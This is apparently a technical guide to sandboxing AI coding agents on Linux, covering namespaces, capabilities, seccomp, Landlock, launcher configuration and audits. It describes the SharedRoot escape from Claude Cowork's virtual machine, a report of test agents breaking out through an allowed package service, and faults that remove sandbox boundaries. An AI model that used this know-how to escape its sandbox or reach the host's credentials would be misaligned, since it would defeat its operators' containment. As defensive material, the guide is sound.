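The ban can break parts of the agent's task. If the test suite starts Chromium, the browser can't build its own sandbox, and the tests may not run unless that sandbox is turned off. A build that starts rootless containers fails. An agent program that normally wraps each command in bubblewrap can't do so under the ban, so every command can access whatever the program needs, such as its connection to the model provider.

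### CVE-2026-46331 on different distributions

A kernel flaw from June 2026, CVE-2026-46331 or "pedit COW", lets us compare these policies. It is in act_pedit, the traffic control module that edits packets. Copy-on-write (COW) is the rule that the kernel must make a private copy of shared data before changing it. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-46331*, the module calculates only once, before a series of edits, how much data to copy. An edit beyond that range changes the shared data, which can include the kernel's in-memory copy of a file. An ordinary user could become root by corrupting such a copy.

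To reach the module, a user needs CAP_NET_ADMIN, and a new user namespace together with a new network namespace provides it. The result therefore depended on each distribution's policy, as University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) sets out:

| Distribution | Policy on user namespaces | Could an ordinary user become root? |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, Debian 13 | Open to everybody | Yes |
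| Ubuntu 24.04 | Restricted, with broad exceptions | Yes, through a profile that permits namespaces |
| Ubuntu 26.04 | Restricted more tightly | Not by this route |

Ubuntu 26.04's kernel had the same flaw, but its restriction blocked an attack that nobody had published when the system was released. This is good evidence for limiting who can create namespaces. The result for Ubuntu 24.04 supports Qualys's criticism, because permissive profiles could still be used to bypass the restriction more than a year after Qualys reported them.

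Linux 6.12.94, 6.18.36, 7.0.13 and 7.1 contain the fix. On a machine without it, an administrator can stop the kernel from loading act_pedit. Ubuntu's *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* notes that this breaks only traffic control rules that use the module, so it would probably break nothing on the developer's laptop. The same post says the flaw might also allow container escapes, although no exploit for that had appeared.

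### The Claude Cowork finding

Researchers at Accomplish AI used the same flaw against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. On a Mac, Cowork's local sessions run commands in a Linux virtual machine. Anthropic had written that this machine received the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". It also wrote that some of the isolation would survive even if the agent became root inside the virtual machine.

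On 23 July 2026 Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, a way for an AI agent to escape its virtual machine on a Mac. The Hacker News reports that the researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message, after which the agent read and wrote files across the Mac without any permission prompt. Each session ran under an ordinary user ID with a seccomp filter, but that user could create user and network namespaces, which let the agent reach a flawed traffic control module. The flaw gave the agent root inside the virtual machine.

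The virtual machine should have confined guest root, but Cowork shared the Mac's entire file tree with the guest as writable and relied on the guest's permissions to reserve it for root. An agent with guest root could therefore open anything the logged-in Mac user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, without breaching the virtual machine's own boundary. Anthropic's statement that nothing else was visible was accurate for the session's ordinary user but not for guest root.

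The escape required four conditions, and each has its own remedy:

| Condition | What rules it out |
|---|---|
| The session could create user namespaces | Forbidding this in the guest, through a kernel setting or a stricter seccomp filter |
| The guest kernel loaded the traffic control module on demand | Turning off automatic loading |
| The guest kernel had CVE-2026-46331 | A patched kernel |
| The host's whole file tree was shared into the guest | Sharing only the folders that the user connected |

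Accomplish AI also suggests a read-only share as a minimum. That would stop the agent from changing files on the Mac, but guest root could still read the keys.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), it reasoned that the escape depended on a flaw in Linux, not in Cowork, and that adopting the Linux patch would resolve it. Oren Yomtov, the principal researcher, disagreed. He argued that flaws of this type regularly appear in the kernel's traffic control code and that a guest kernel is always at least one fix behind. The patch closes this route, but a virtual machine is meant to protect the host even when the guest kernel fails, and sharing the whole file tree removed that protection for the user's files. Anthropic decided what to share, and the Linux patch does not address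 that decision.

Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been running local sessions. The researchers demonstrated the escape on their own Mac, and SOCRadar found no confirmed case of attackers using it.

Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. Notebookcheck reported that the change came in early July, before the public disclosure, with the release that brought Cowork to the web and phones. In a cloud session, the agent's code runs on Anthropic's servers, so root in that guest does not by itself give access to the Mac's file tree. The agent can still use local files while the desktop app is open and connected.

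Existing desktop installations can still run sessions locally. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* describes a switch for this, but the newest version of the app lacks the switch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, local users are still exposed unless they harden the setup themselves. The Hacker News describes the flaw as patched in one passage and unfixed in another, so anyone who runs Cowork locally should check the guest kernel version and which host folders the guest can reach.

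## Building the container: capabilities, system call filters and the choice of tool

A launcher such as bubblewrap or runc applies the sandbox's restrictions one by one to a process that then becomes the agent. The order matters because some restrictions remove a power, such as mounting filesystems, that other steps need.

### From the start command to the first instruction

1. Join the cgroup. A process outside the sandbox moves the launcher into the agent's group, because the new file tree won't contain the cgroup filesystem. It should do so early, since memory that a process has already used stays on the old group's account.

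2. Create the namespaces. One call creates the user namespace together with the mount, PID, network, IPC and UTS namespaces that belong to it. The launcher's child process starts inside them and holds every capability there.

3. Write the UID map. The child waits while the parent writes the map, directly for a single ID or through newuidmap for a range. If the child started another program before the map existed, it would lose its capabilities.

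4. Build the file tree. The child mounts what the agent needs, switches roots and detaches the host's tree. All of this requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the new user namespace.

5. Drop capabilities. The child changes to its final user ID, empties its bounding set and gives up the capabilities it still holds. It has to empty the bounding set while it still has CAP_SETPCAP.

6. Set no_new_privs. With this flag on, no program that the process or its descendants start can gain privileges from a set-user-ID bit or from capabilities attached to its file. Nothing can clear the flag again.

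7. Apply Landlock. A process under Landlock's file rules cannot mount anything or switch roots, so the file tree must be complete by now.

8. Load the seccomp filter. The filter refuses several of the calls that the launcher has just used, so it comes last. It must still allow the call that starts the agent.

9. Execute the agent. The launcher closes files that the agent should not inherit, removes tokens from the environment and replaces itself with the agent program. All the restrictions stay in force for the agent and for every command it runs.

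A process without CAP_SYS_ADMIN in its user namespace must set no_new_privs before the kernel lets it use Landlock or seccomp. Otherwise a user could start sudo under a filter that makes chosen system calls fail, and so confuse a program running as root. Codex CLI ran into this rule, and OpenAI's *linux sandbox* records a change that sets the flag early to avoid the kernel's refusals.

Launchers perform these steps in different orders. Docker doesn't set no_new_privs unless the operator asks for it, so runc normally has to load the filter while it still has CAP_SYS_ADMIN, before it drops capabilities. If the operator asks for the flag, runc loads the filter just before it executes the program, so the filter has to allow fewer of runc's own calls. Bubblewrap sets the flag almost as soon as it starts, which works because the flag takes effect only when a process executes a program. A launcher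 that calls newuidmap cannot set it that early, because newuidmap would start without its privileges.

Codex CLI uses two programs to set up its sandbox. Bubblewrap creates the namespaces and the file tree, then starts a helper inside them. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the helper sets no_new_privs and loads the seccomp filter. AppArmor profiles also take effect after some of the setup is done. The containerd Book's *Chapter 7* explains that Docker's profile blocks mounting, but the runtime makes its own mounts before the profile attaches.

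Most mistakes in the order make the launch fail with "Operation not permitted". A launcher that ignores the error is more dangerous, because the agent then runs with a layer missing. The Codex CLI change that set the flag early also made the program skip its read-only mounts and continue with Landlock alone if the kernel blocked the creation of a user namespace.

### Docker's 14 capabilities

Docker gives root in a container the capability mask 00000000a80425fb. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits, and the rightmost bit is capability 0. The digits "a8" set bits 31, 29 and 27, "04" sets bit 18, "25" sets bits 13, 10 and 8, and "fb" sets bits 7 to 3, 1 and 0.

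| Bit | Capability | What it permits | Use in the running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | CAP_CHOWN | Giving a file to any owner | Installing system packages |
| 1 | CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE | Ignoring a file's permission bits | Installing system packages |
| 3 | CAP_FOWNER | Acting as the owner of any file, for example to change its mode | Installing system packages |
| 4 | CAP_FSETID | Keeping set-user-ID bits on a file that changes | None |
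| 5 | CAP_KILL | Sending signals to other users' processes | None |
| 6 | CAP_SETGID | Switching to any group | Package managers that switch users |
| 7 | CAP_SETUID | Switching to any user | Package managers that switch users |
| 8 | CAP_SETPCAP | Removing capabilities from the bounding set | None after the launch |
| 10 | CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE | Listening on ports below 1024 | None, since test servers can use higher ports |
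| 13 | CAP_NET_RAW | Sending and receiving raw network packets | None |
| 18 | CAP_SYS_CHROOT | Calling chroot | None |
| 27 | CAP_MKNOD | Creating device files | None |
| 29 | CAP_AUDIT_WRITE | Writing to the kernel's audit log | None |
| 31 | CAP_SETFCAP | Attaching capabilities to program files | None |

Red Hat lists the same 14 capabilities, and so does Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary*, which follows a published security benchmark for Docker. Red Hat's list is old, and a Docker release or an administrator can change the default. The CapBnd line of /proc/1/status inside a running container shows the mask that applies.

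The developer's build needs none of the 14 capabilities, because it runs as user 1000 and writes only to files that user owns. The exception is installing system packages as root, which she can do once, when she builds the container image. The agent's container can then start with `--cap-drop=ALL`. Datadog warns that removing CAP_NET_RAW may break some networking tools, but it is still worth removing because an attacker needed it to exploit the kernel flaw CVE-2020-14386.

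If the container starts under user ID 1000, the agent holds no capabilities, but its bounding set still contains all 14, and a set-user-ID program such as the image's own sudo could restore them. Red Hat notes that a process cannot regain capabilities that the container tool has dropped, even through such a program. The no_new_privs flag also prevents sudo from restoring them, because sudo then starts without root's ID. But the flag does not remove capabilities from a process that is already root, so a container that runs as root still needs `--cap-drop`.

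### What a seccomp filter can check

Docker's default seccomp profile allows only the system calls it lists and returns a permission error for all others. According to Docker, it blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls and is "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility".

Many of these calls would fail anyway. The kernel already refuses to mount filesystems, load modules or restart the machine for a process without the right capability, and the filter is a second barrier if the kernel omits a check, as it did in CVE-2022-0492. The filter does more where no capability stands in the way:

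- Docker blocks io_uring because attackers can exploit flaws in it to break out of containers.
- It blocks access to the kernel's keyring, a store for keys and tokens that namespaces do not separate.
- It blocks the creation of user namespaces, which the kernel otherwise allows to ordinary users.
- It blocks sockets of the type AF_ALG, which lead to the kernel's encryption code. Docker added this rule because of CVE-2026-31431, the flaw that let a 732-byte script turn an ordinary user into root.

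Updating Docker does not add the AF_ALG rule to a custom profile that an operator copied from Docker's before the rule existed. The rule also doesn't apply if an operator turned the filter off to fix a failing build.

Docker can single out AF_ALG because a program passes the socket type as a number in a register, where the filter can read it. Some architectures, including 32-bit x86, also have an older call, socketcall, which receives its arguments through a pointer to memory. The filter can read only the pointer, so Docker denies the whole call on those architectures.

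The same limit matters more for clone3, one of the calls that start processes and threads. Its predecessor, clone, takes its flags in a register. Seven of them each request a new namespace, and together they form the bit mask 0x7E020000. A filter can allow clone only when none of these bits is set, which lets the build start compilers and threads but not create a user namespace. Clone3 instead takes the address of a structure in memory that contains the flags. A filter can't read that structure, so it can't distinguish a call that starts a compiler thread from one that creates a user namespace, and it has to allow or refuse all clone3 calls.

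Allowing clone3 would let programs bypass the rule for clone. If the filter blocks clone3 with "Operation not permitted", programs fail because the C library doesn't fall back to clone after that error. Filters usually return ENOSYS instead, the error for a call that the kernel doesn't have. The C library then tries clone, whose flags the filter can check.

Seccomp can also pause a system call while another process, the supervisor, decides how to handle it. The supervisor can read the structure that the call points to in the caller's memory. But if it lets the call continue, the kernel reads that memory again, and another thread of the program may have changed the contents in the meantime. A supervisor that inspects arguments this way needs further protection against such changes.

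### What Landlock covers

Landlock avoids this race for files. It checks the file that the kernel has actually found, so a program gains nothing by changing the text of the path. Its coverage has grown with each version of its interface:

| Version | Linux release | What a policy can restrict from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Moving or linking files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
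| 3 | 6.2 | Cutting a file short |
| 4 | 6.7 | Listening on and connecting to TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Control requests to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals and abstract Unix sockets that lead out of the sandbox |
| 10 | After 6.18 | UDP ports |
| 12 | After 6.18 | Capabilities and namespaces |

The gaps in older versions are serious when sandboxing an agent. On a kernel with version 2, an agent without permission to write to the developer's documents could still empty them. Before version 6, it could also stop her editor.

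Under version 7 of Landlock, which Linux 6.18 provides, the agent can still find out whether a file exists and how large it is. It can also change the mode of any file that user 1000 owns. Network rules specify a port but not an address, so allowing port 443 lets the agent connect to any HTTPS server on that port. Version 7 also doesn't block connections to sockets with a path in the file tree, such as ssh-agent's. No version of Landlock limits memory or processor time.

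Landlock rules can only permit access that the policy otherwise denies. If a rule makes the repository writable, no other rule in the same policy can make .git inside it read-only. Bind mounts can do this, and OpenAI's Codex still uses bubblewrap for policies with such exceptions.

### Sandlock: a sandbox without namespaces

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock from Landlock, seccomp and a supervisor. It doesn't need root, a user namespace, a cgroup or a container image, so the developer can run it on a machine where the administrator has forbidden unprivileged user namespaces.

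Sandlock leaves decisions to the kernel when they can be made before the program starts. Landlock limits which directories the program can read and write, and seccomp blocks calls that Landlock does not cover. The supervisor handles the rest, such as connections to named hosts. It looks up each permitted hostname once at the start and keeps that address, so a later DNS change cannot redirect the agent. If Sandlock cannot decide safely, it blocks the call. It does not run if Landlock's version is below 6.

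To avoid the race over memory, the supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself on the program's own socket. It never lets the original request continue. For the call that starts a new program, Sandlock must read the arguments, so it first freezes every thread and process that could change them. According to the paper, the arguments are still only a hint, because an agent can rename a forbidden tool or write its own. They can be used to detect when the work has moved to a new stage. When the test runner starts, for example, Sandlock can withdraw the network access that the package installation needed.

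Sandlock can also collect the agent's file changes in a separate place for the developer to accept or discard. This would let her inspect a changed build script before it reaches her repository. It can also run consecutive commands in a pipeline under different policies, so a command that reads private data has no network access, and the next command receives only what the first one writes to the pipe. The kernel enforces the separation, but a hijacked command can still choose what it sends through the pipe.

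On a six-core laptop-class processor, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and about 260 milliseconds in Docker, roughly 44 times as long. The benchmark used Docker with a root service; elsewhere the paper lists about 300 milliseconds for rootless Docker. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each would take about 8 seconds of every minute, against 0.2 seconds for Sandlock. A developer who runs all of a task's commands in one container waits for startup only once, so the difference matters mainly where each command needs its own policy.

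Wang and Zheng tested the protection with ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted directories or connecting to a host that is not on the list. All ten gave the intended result, which confirms that the rules work as written, but none was an attempt to break out. Wang and Zheng also tried Python, make, Node.js and pytest, which ran unmodified once Sandlock gave them their temporary directories.

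Wang and Zheng trust the kernel, the supervisor and the agent program that starts the sandbox. Their threat model excludes deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Without cgroups, the supervisor counts the memory a program requests and ends the program if the total exceeds the limit. This count misses some memory, such as growth of the main thread's stack. The supervisor limits processor time by repeatedly pausing and resuming the processes. Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient for code that is faulty but not malicious, and concede that cgroups are stronger against a program that tries to exhaust memory. For hostile code from many customers on one machine, they recommend a microVM.

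### Choosing a launcher

| | Privilege needed | Layers by default | Start-up in Wang and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| bubblewrap | Permission to create user namespaces | User and mount namespaces, no_new_privs, no capabilities for an ordinary user. Other namespaces and a seccomp filter on request | About 30 ms |
| Docker with a root service | Access to the service, which amounts to root | Mount, PID, network, IPC and UTS namespaces, a cgroup, 14 capabilities, seccomp, and AppArmor or SELinux where the host has them | About 260 ms |
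| Rootless Docker or Podman | User namespaces and a range of subordinate IDs | A user namespace, most of Docker's other layers without AppArmor, and limits that depend on cgroup version 2 and systemd | About 300 ms for Docker, not measured in the benchmark |
| Sandlock | None beyond a kernel with Landlock version 6 | Landlock, no_new_privs, seccomp and the supervisor | About 6 ms |

Bubblewrap comes from desktop Linux, where it grew out of Flatpak around 2016 (kumestra, *Bubblewrap*). In *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux*, Senko says he chose it for his coding agents because he wanted them to have his usual tools and write access to only the current project, while he could open the same files in his editor. The running case has the same needs. Senko describes bubblewrap as using cgroups, but it has no option to set a resource limit, so another program has to do that.

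Docker suits a build that needs a different Linux distribution or a fixed set of packages, because its containers start from an image. On the developer's laptop, a rootless tool under a separate account can run the same images without a root service. Sandlock is the best fit where user namespaces are unavailable or the rules have to change during a task. It is the newest of the four tools, and its developers ran the only published test of it.

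### What Claude Code and Codex CLI use

Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Anthropic and OpenAI do publish enough to compare their coding agents on Linux. The entries for Claude Code come from Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, and those for Codex CLI from the README of its Linux sandbox and from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of April and May.

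| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Mechanism | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter against Unix sockets | bubblewrap, no_new_privs and a seccomp network filter |
| Files that commands can read | The whole computer, except paths that the user denies | The whole computer, except paths that the user denies |
| Files that commands can write | The working directory, a temporary directory and any added directories | The workspace, which includes /tmp |
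| Read-only inside the repository | Git hooks and configuration, editor settings, Claude Code's own settings | All of .git, .codex and .agents |
| Network | Through a proxy that asks about each new host | Off |
| If the sandbox can't start | Commands run without it | A warning at start-up |

Codex CLI switched from Landlock to bubblewrap in version 0.115. According to OpenAI's README, Landlock is now only a fallback that the user has to request, although *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) still describes bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp as three stacked layers.

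By default, neither Claude Code nor Codex CLI stops a sandboxed command from reading the developer's SSH keys. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to hide, and Codex CLI makes the host's whole file tree readable. Cutting off the command's network access doesn't fully contain the keys, because the agent program runs outside the sandbox and sends the command's output to the model provider. The user has to deny access to the paths explicitly. Codex CLI also accepts patterns, such as one that matches every .env file, but it looks for matching files before it starts the sandbox, so a file that appears later stays readable.

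Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's tools for reading and editing files run outside it, under separate permission rules. MCP servers and hooks also run outside it. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again without the sandbox, and the retry needs no new approval if a rule already allows the command. A developer who relies on the sandbox needs two settings. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents the retry, and setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit when bubblewrap is missing, instead of running commands unprotected.

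On Ubuntu 24.04, both products need an AppArmor profile for bubblewrap. Anthropic's instructions add one that permits bubblewrap to create user namespaces. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends the AppArmor project's stricter profile, which is safer.

Inside a Docker container, the kernel usually refuses to let either sandbox mount a new /proc. Claude Code then offers a weaker mode that reuses the container's /proc and exposes information about other processes. Codex CLI can also run without mounting a new /proc. OpenAI's *linux sandbox* explains that Codex CLI must also request a user namespace explicitly, because bubblewrap does not create one automatically for a process that runs as root. In either case, the outer container has to provide the isolation that the inner sandbox loses.

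### A full configuration for the coding agent

The lines below, joined in order, form one command for the developer's laptop. Her home directory is /home/dev, and a proxy outside the sandbox listens on a socket and allows connections only to the model provider and the package registry.

| Line | Threat it answers |
|---|---|
| `systemd-run --user --scope -p MemoryMax=4G -p MemorySwapMax=0 -p CPUQuota=200% -p TasksMax=256` | A runaway test exhausts the laptop's memory, processor time or process IDs |
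| `bwrap --unshare-user --disable-userns` | The agent creates its own namespaces to reach flawed firewall or traffic control code |
| `--unshare-pid --unshare-ipc --unshare-uts --unshare-cgroup` | The agent stops or inspects the editor and the password manager |
| `--unshare-net` | The agent sends out source code directly, attacks other machines or uses a database on the laptop |
| `--new-session --die-with-parent` | The agent types commands into the terminal that started it, or keeps running after the launcher ends |
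| `--clearenv --setenv PATH /usr/local/bin:/usr/bin --setenv HOME /home/dev` | The agent reads access tokens from environment variables |
| `--ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/bin /bin --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64` | The agent replaces a compiler or another program that she later runs |
| `--ro-bind /etc/ssl /etc/ssl` | The agent reads the rest of the system's configuration |
| `--proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp` | The agent reads other programs' process details and temporary files, or uses the webcam |
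| `--tmpfs /home/dev` | The agent reads her SSH keys and other repositories, or changes her shell's start-up files |
| `--bind /home/dev/project /home/dev/project` | The agent changes files outside the one repository |
| `--ro-bind /home/dev/project/.git /home/dev/project/.git` | The agent adds a git hook that later runs outside the sandbox |
| `--ro-bind /run/user/1000/agent-proxy.sock /run/proxy.sock` | The agent contacts hosts that are not on the proxy's list |
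| `--setenv HTTPS_PROXY http://127.0.0.1:3128` | None. Programs need it to find the proxy |
| `--seccomp 10` | The agent attacks the kernel through calls that the build never uses |
| `-- /usr/local/bin/start-agent` | None. This script starts the relay to the proxy's socket and then the agent |

Bubblewrap applies its file options from left to right, so the empty home directory has to come first, then the writable repository, then its read-only .git. The other paths a build needs vary by distribution. Some compilers on Debian, for example, require /etc/alternatives.

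The number 10 is the file descriptor from which bubblewrap reads a compiled seccomp filter. A filter with the same rules as Docker's default, including returning ENOSYS for clone3, is a reasonable start. It must allow Unix sockets because the relay uses one. Codex CLI starts its relay before loading the filter, so it can stop the agent's commands from creating Unix sockets. Allowing them here weakens the sandbox only slightly, because the proxy's socket is the only one in the file tree.

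The command doesn't set capabilities or no_new_privs because bubblewrap sets no_new_privs itself and leaves user 1000 with no capabilities. The command also doesn't use Landlock. Every file that Landlock would restrict is already missing from the tree or read-only, so it would help only if there were a mistake in the mounts.

The memory and process limits in the systemd line work with systemd's default settings, but CPUQuota takes effect only if systemd has delegated the CPU controller to ordinary users. The slides from UT Austin recommend checking the counters in memory.events and pids.events after a job to see whether it hit a limit, rather than guessing from missing output.

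The agent also needs a key for its model provider. If the developer passes it in with `--setenv`, every test and package script can read it. Claude Code's own sandbox can avoid this by giving commands only a placeholder. Its proxy then inserts the real key into requests to permitted hosts, which requires decrypting the traffic.

For the test run, she can use the same command without the proxy's socket, so the tests have no outside connection. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex separates the work similarly. Its setup stage has access to the network and secrets while it installs packages. The service then removes the secrets before starting the agent, which runs offline by default.

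A process that escaped from this sandbox would run as user 1000, so the separate account and cloned repository suggested for rootless containers are worthwhile here too.

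## Checking a sandbox for faults in its configuration and runtime

A sandbox can start without an error and still lack one of its layers. For example, a user's CPUQuota setting has no effect if systemd doesn't delegate the CPU controller to ordinary users. Similarly, by default Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed when bubblewrap is missing. Reading the kernel's records of a running process can reveal such gaps. The version of any container runtime also needs checking, because a flaw in the runtime can defeat a correct configuration.

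### Reading the restrictions of a running process

The developer starts the sandbox and has the agent run a command that lasts a few minutes. From an ordinary terminal outside the sandbox, she finds the command's process ID in the cgroup.procs file of the agent's cgroup. She uses a process the agent started because the first process in a sandbox may belong to the launcher and have different privileges. Reading from outside keeps the agent from falsifying the output.

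In the table, PID stands for the command's process ID. The sound values are those for the bubblewrap command in the previous section.

| What to read | Where | Sound value | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ID | `Uid` in /proc/PID/status | 1000, or the ID of a separate agent account | 0 |
| UID map | /proc/PID/uid_map | `1000 1000 1` | A range that includes the host's user 0 |
| Namespaces | The links in /proc/PID/ns | Numbers that differ from the terminal's own, except for the time namespace | The same number as the terminal for any other type |
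| Capabilities | `CapEff` and `CapBnd` in /proc/PID/status | 0000000000000000 | Any other digit |
| no_new_privs | `NoNewPrivs` in the same file | 1 | 0 |
| System call filter | `Seccomp` in the same file | 2 | 0, which means no filter |
| Mounts | /proc/PID/mountinfo | The mounts in the launch command, with only the repository and in-memory filesystems writable | The home directory, or a whole disk |
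| Open files | /proc/PID/fd | The terminal, pipes and files in the sandbox | A directory on the host |
| Resource limits | The limit files of the group that /proc/PID/cgroup names | 4294967296 for memory, 0 for swap, `200000 100000` for the processor, 256 for processes | `max`, or a missing file |
| Services | Network interfaces and sockets, from inside the sandbox | Loopback and /run/proxy.sock | Any other interface, or any socket the agent didn't create |

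The UID map looks different from inside the sandbox. According to the Linux man-pages, the second number refers to the reader's user namespace if the reader and the process are in different ones, and to the parent namespace if they share one. If Bubblewrap nests one user namespace in another, the agent can see `1000 0 1` where the developer sees `1000 1000 1` on the host. The 0 is harmless because it is root in the intermediate namespace, which is user 1000 on the host. An empty file means that nobody has written a map yet.

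A seccomp value of 2 shows only that the process has a filter, which could be Docker's default or one that refuses a single obscure call. The developer can test part of the filter by trying to create a user namespace from inside the sandbox. A filter like Docker's returns the error "Operation not permitted". "No space left on device" means the call got past the filter but hit the namespace limit set by `--disable-userns`.

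Each line in mountinfo has two sets of options, separated by a dash. The first set applies to this mount and the second to the whole filesystem, so a read-only view of /usr can have "ro" before the dash and "rw" after it. The fourth field gives the directory within the source filesystem. If it is "/" and the source is the laptop's disk, the sandbox contains that entire filesystem. A tag such as "shared:25" is a problem if the host's mountinfo has a shared mount with the same number, because mounts then spread between the host and the sandbox in both directions.

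Whoever checks the cgroup limits also has to read those of the groups above, since the lowest limit between the group and the top of the tree applies. A missing cpu.max file means nobody has enabled the CPU controller for the group. The cgroup filesystem should not appear in the mount list, because the agent could use it to change limits that belong to user 1000.

To check which services the sandbox can reach, the developer should try connecting to them from inside it. Direct connections to any outside address and to her database on the laptop should fail. Requests through the proxy should succeed for the package registry and fail for a host that is not on the allowlist. She should then repeat the failed attempts from an ordinary terminal outside the sandbox, where they should succeed, because a mistyped address would fail in both places. She should also search the sandbox's file tree for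 sockets, because /proc/net/unix lists only Unix sockets created in the sandbox's own network namespace and omits any that a mount brought in from the host.

A script can take these readings at every start and prevent the agent from starting in the sandbox if a value differs from the expected one. Repeating the check matters because upgrading the kernel, Docker or systemd can change a default between sessions. The script and the launch configuration must be stored outside the repository. If the agent can edit a project's container settings, it can add a mount or a capability that takes effect in the next session.

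### Two processes with the same capability mask

Suppose an operator inspects two containers and finds user ID 0 and the capability mask 000001ffffffffff in each. The mask has bits 0 to 40 set, which represent all the capabilities that current kernels define. The containers differ only in their UID maps and user namespaces.

| | First container | Second container |
|---|---|---|
| `CapEff` | 000001ffffffffff | 000001ffffffffff |
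| UID map | `0 0 4294967295` | `0 100000 65536` |
| User namespace | The host's initial one | Its own |
| Root in the container is, on the host | Root | User 100000 |
| Loading a kernel module | The capability check passes | The capability check fails |
| Mounting the laptop's disk | The capability check passes | The capability check fails |
| Mounting a tmpfs in its own mount namespace | Works | Works |
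| Reading a host file that only root may read | Works, if the file is in its tree | Fails |

When either process tries to load a module, the kernel checks whether it holds CAP_SYS_MODULE in the initial user namespace. The first process belongs to that namespace, so its mask applies there and it passes the check. Only another layer, such as a seccomp filter, can still stop it. The second process holds the same capability only in a child namespace, so it fails the check.

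The kernel displays the ID map `0 0 4294967295` for the initial user namespace. This map covers every possible ID except the last, which some system calls use to mean "no user". It doesn't prove that a process is in the initial namespace, because a privileged process can write the same map for a child namespace. The operator can check by reading the link `/proc/PID/ns/user`, which shows the number 4026531837 for the initial user namespace.

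In a child user namespace with an identity map, a process with a full capability mask can't load modules or mount disks. It is still user 0 on the host when file permissions are checked, so it can change any of root's files in its tree. A process with user ID 0 and an empty mask in the initial user namespace also needs attention, because it owns everything that root owns, even though it can't override permissions.

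An operator who reads the second container's map from inside a nested sandbox may see `0 0 65536` and wrongly conclude that the container's root is host root. Reading the map from the host's initial user namespace avoids this error, because the kernel then shows the second number as a host ID.

### Configuration faults

Operators usually introduce the faults below to make a failing build or test work.

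| Fault | How it appears in the readings | Boundary it removes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | A full capability mask, no seccomp filter, the host's disks in /dev | The limits on capabilities, system calls and devices, and the covers over /proc and /sys | Start without it and add only the device or permission that the build needs |
| The container engine's control socket inside the sandbox | docker.sock or podman.sock among the sockets | All of them, because the engine starts new containers with whatever mounts and privileges the agent requests | Remove the socket and build images outside, or give the agent a rootless engine under a separate account |
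| Writable host directories | A writable mount whose source is not the repository | The file tree, since programs on the host later run or trust what the agent wrote | Mount the directory read-only, or give the agent a copy |
| Shared PID namespace | The same number as the host for `pid` in /proc/PID/ns | The separation between the agent's processes and all others | A PID namespace of its own, with a new /proc |
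| Added capabilities | A nonzero `CapEff` | The kernel check that each capability overrides | Drop them all, or grant the one that the tests need inside a user namespace |

The control socket is the easiest of these to miss. The agent's process can have no capabilities, a strict filter and separate namespaces, so every check except the list of sockets looks sound. Some operators put a proxy in front of the socket that permits only certain kinds of request. This helps only if the proxy also examines the contents of each request, because an ordinary request to create a container can name any host directory to mount. Even a rootless engine would expose the developer's SSH keys if it ran under her account.

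Writable package caches on the host need particular care. Developers share them with a sandbox so that builds don't have to download everything again. The agent can then alter a cached package, and another project on the laptop may install it outside the sandbox. Giving the agent a separate cache takes up some disk space but removes this risk. Writable directories that hold start-up scripts, user services or programs on the developer's search path are worse, because the host runs their contents without any further build.

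Sharing the host's PID namespace is more dangerous in combination with other settings. A default Docker container has 14 capabilities, including CAP_KILL. If the container's root is also the host's root, a shared PID namespace lets the agent stop any process on the machine. If the operator has also added CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which debuggers need, the agent may be able to read and change the memory of those processes. A debugger that only attaches to programs inside the sandbox works with a separate PID namespace.

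The `docker inspect` command prints the settings a container was created with, including its mounts, added capabilities and privileged flag, so it is a quick way to check many containers for these faults. It doesn't replace the readings from `/proc`, because the agent may be running in a process that was started later in the container with different privileges.

### Services on the allowlist

The developer's proxy connects only to the model provider and the package registry. Each is a running program with flaws of its own, and an agent that takes control of it can use its credentials and network connections. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that people usually judge an allowlist by what data could leave through each entry and overlook what the destination can reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in an isolated test environment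 reached the public internet in July 2026 by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the internal package service they were allowed to use.

An operator cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported, so the service needs limits that hold even after an agent has taken it over. GitLab recommends four measures for a package service:

- Block the requests that a build never makes. A build downloads files, and has no reason to call the service's administration, configuration or token renewal functions.
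- Restrict the service's own outgoing connections to the registries it copies from.
- Watch its traffic. Builds make short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed, so long connections, bulk uploads and a series of requests for missing packages stand out.
- Protect every internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it were open to the internet.

Restricting outgoing connections is the most valuable of the four, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It has to happen on the network or in the host's firewall, since an attacker who controls the service can change the service's own settings. If several agents share a package service, each should have its own download-only credential. Otherwise the agents can use the service to pass files between sandboxes that the operator meant to keep apart.

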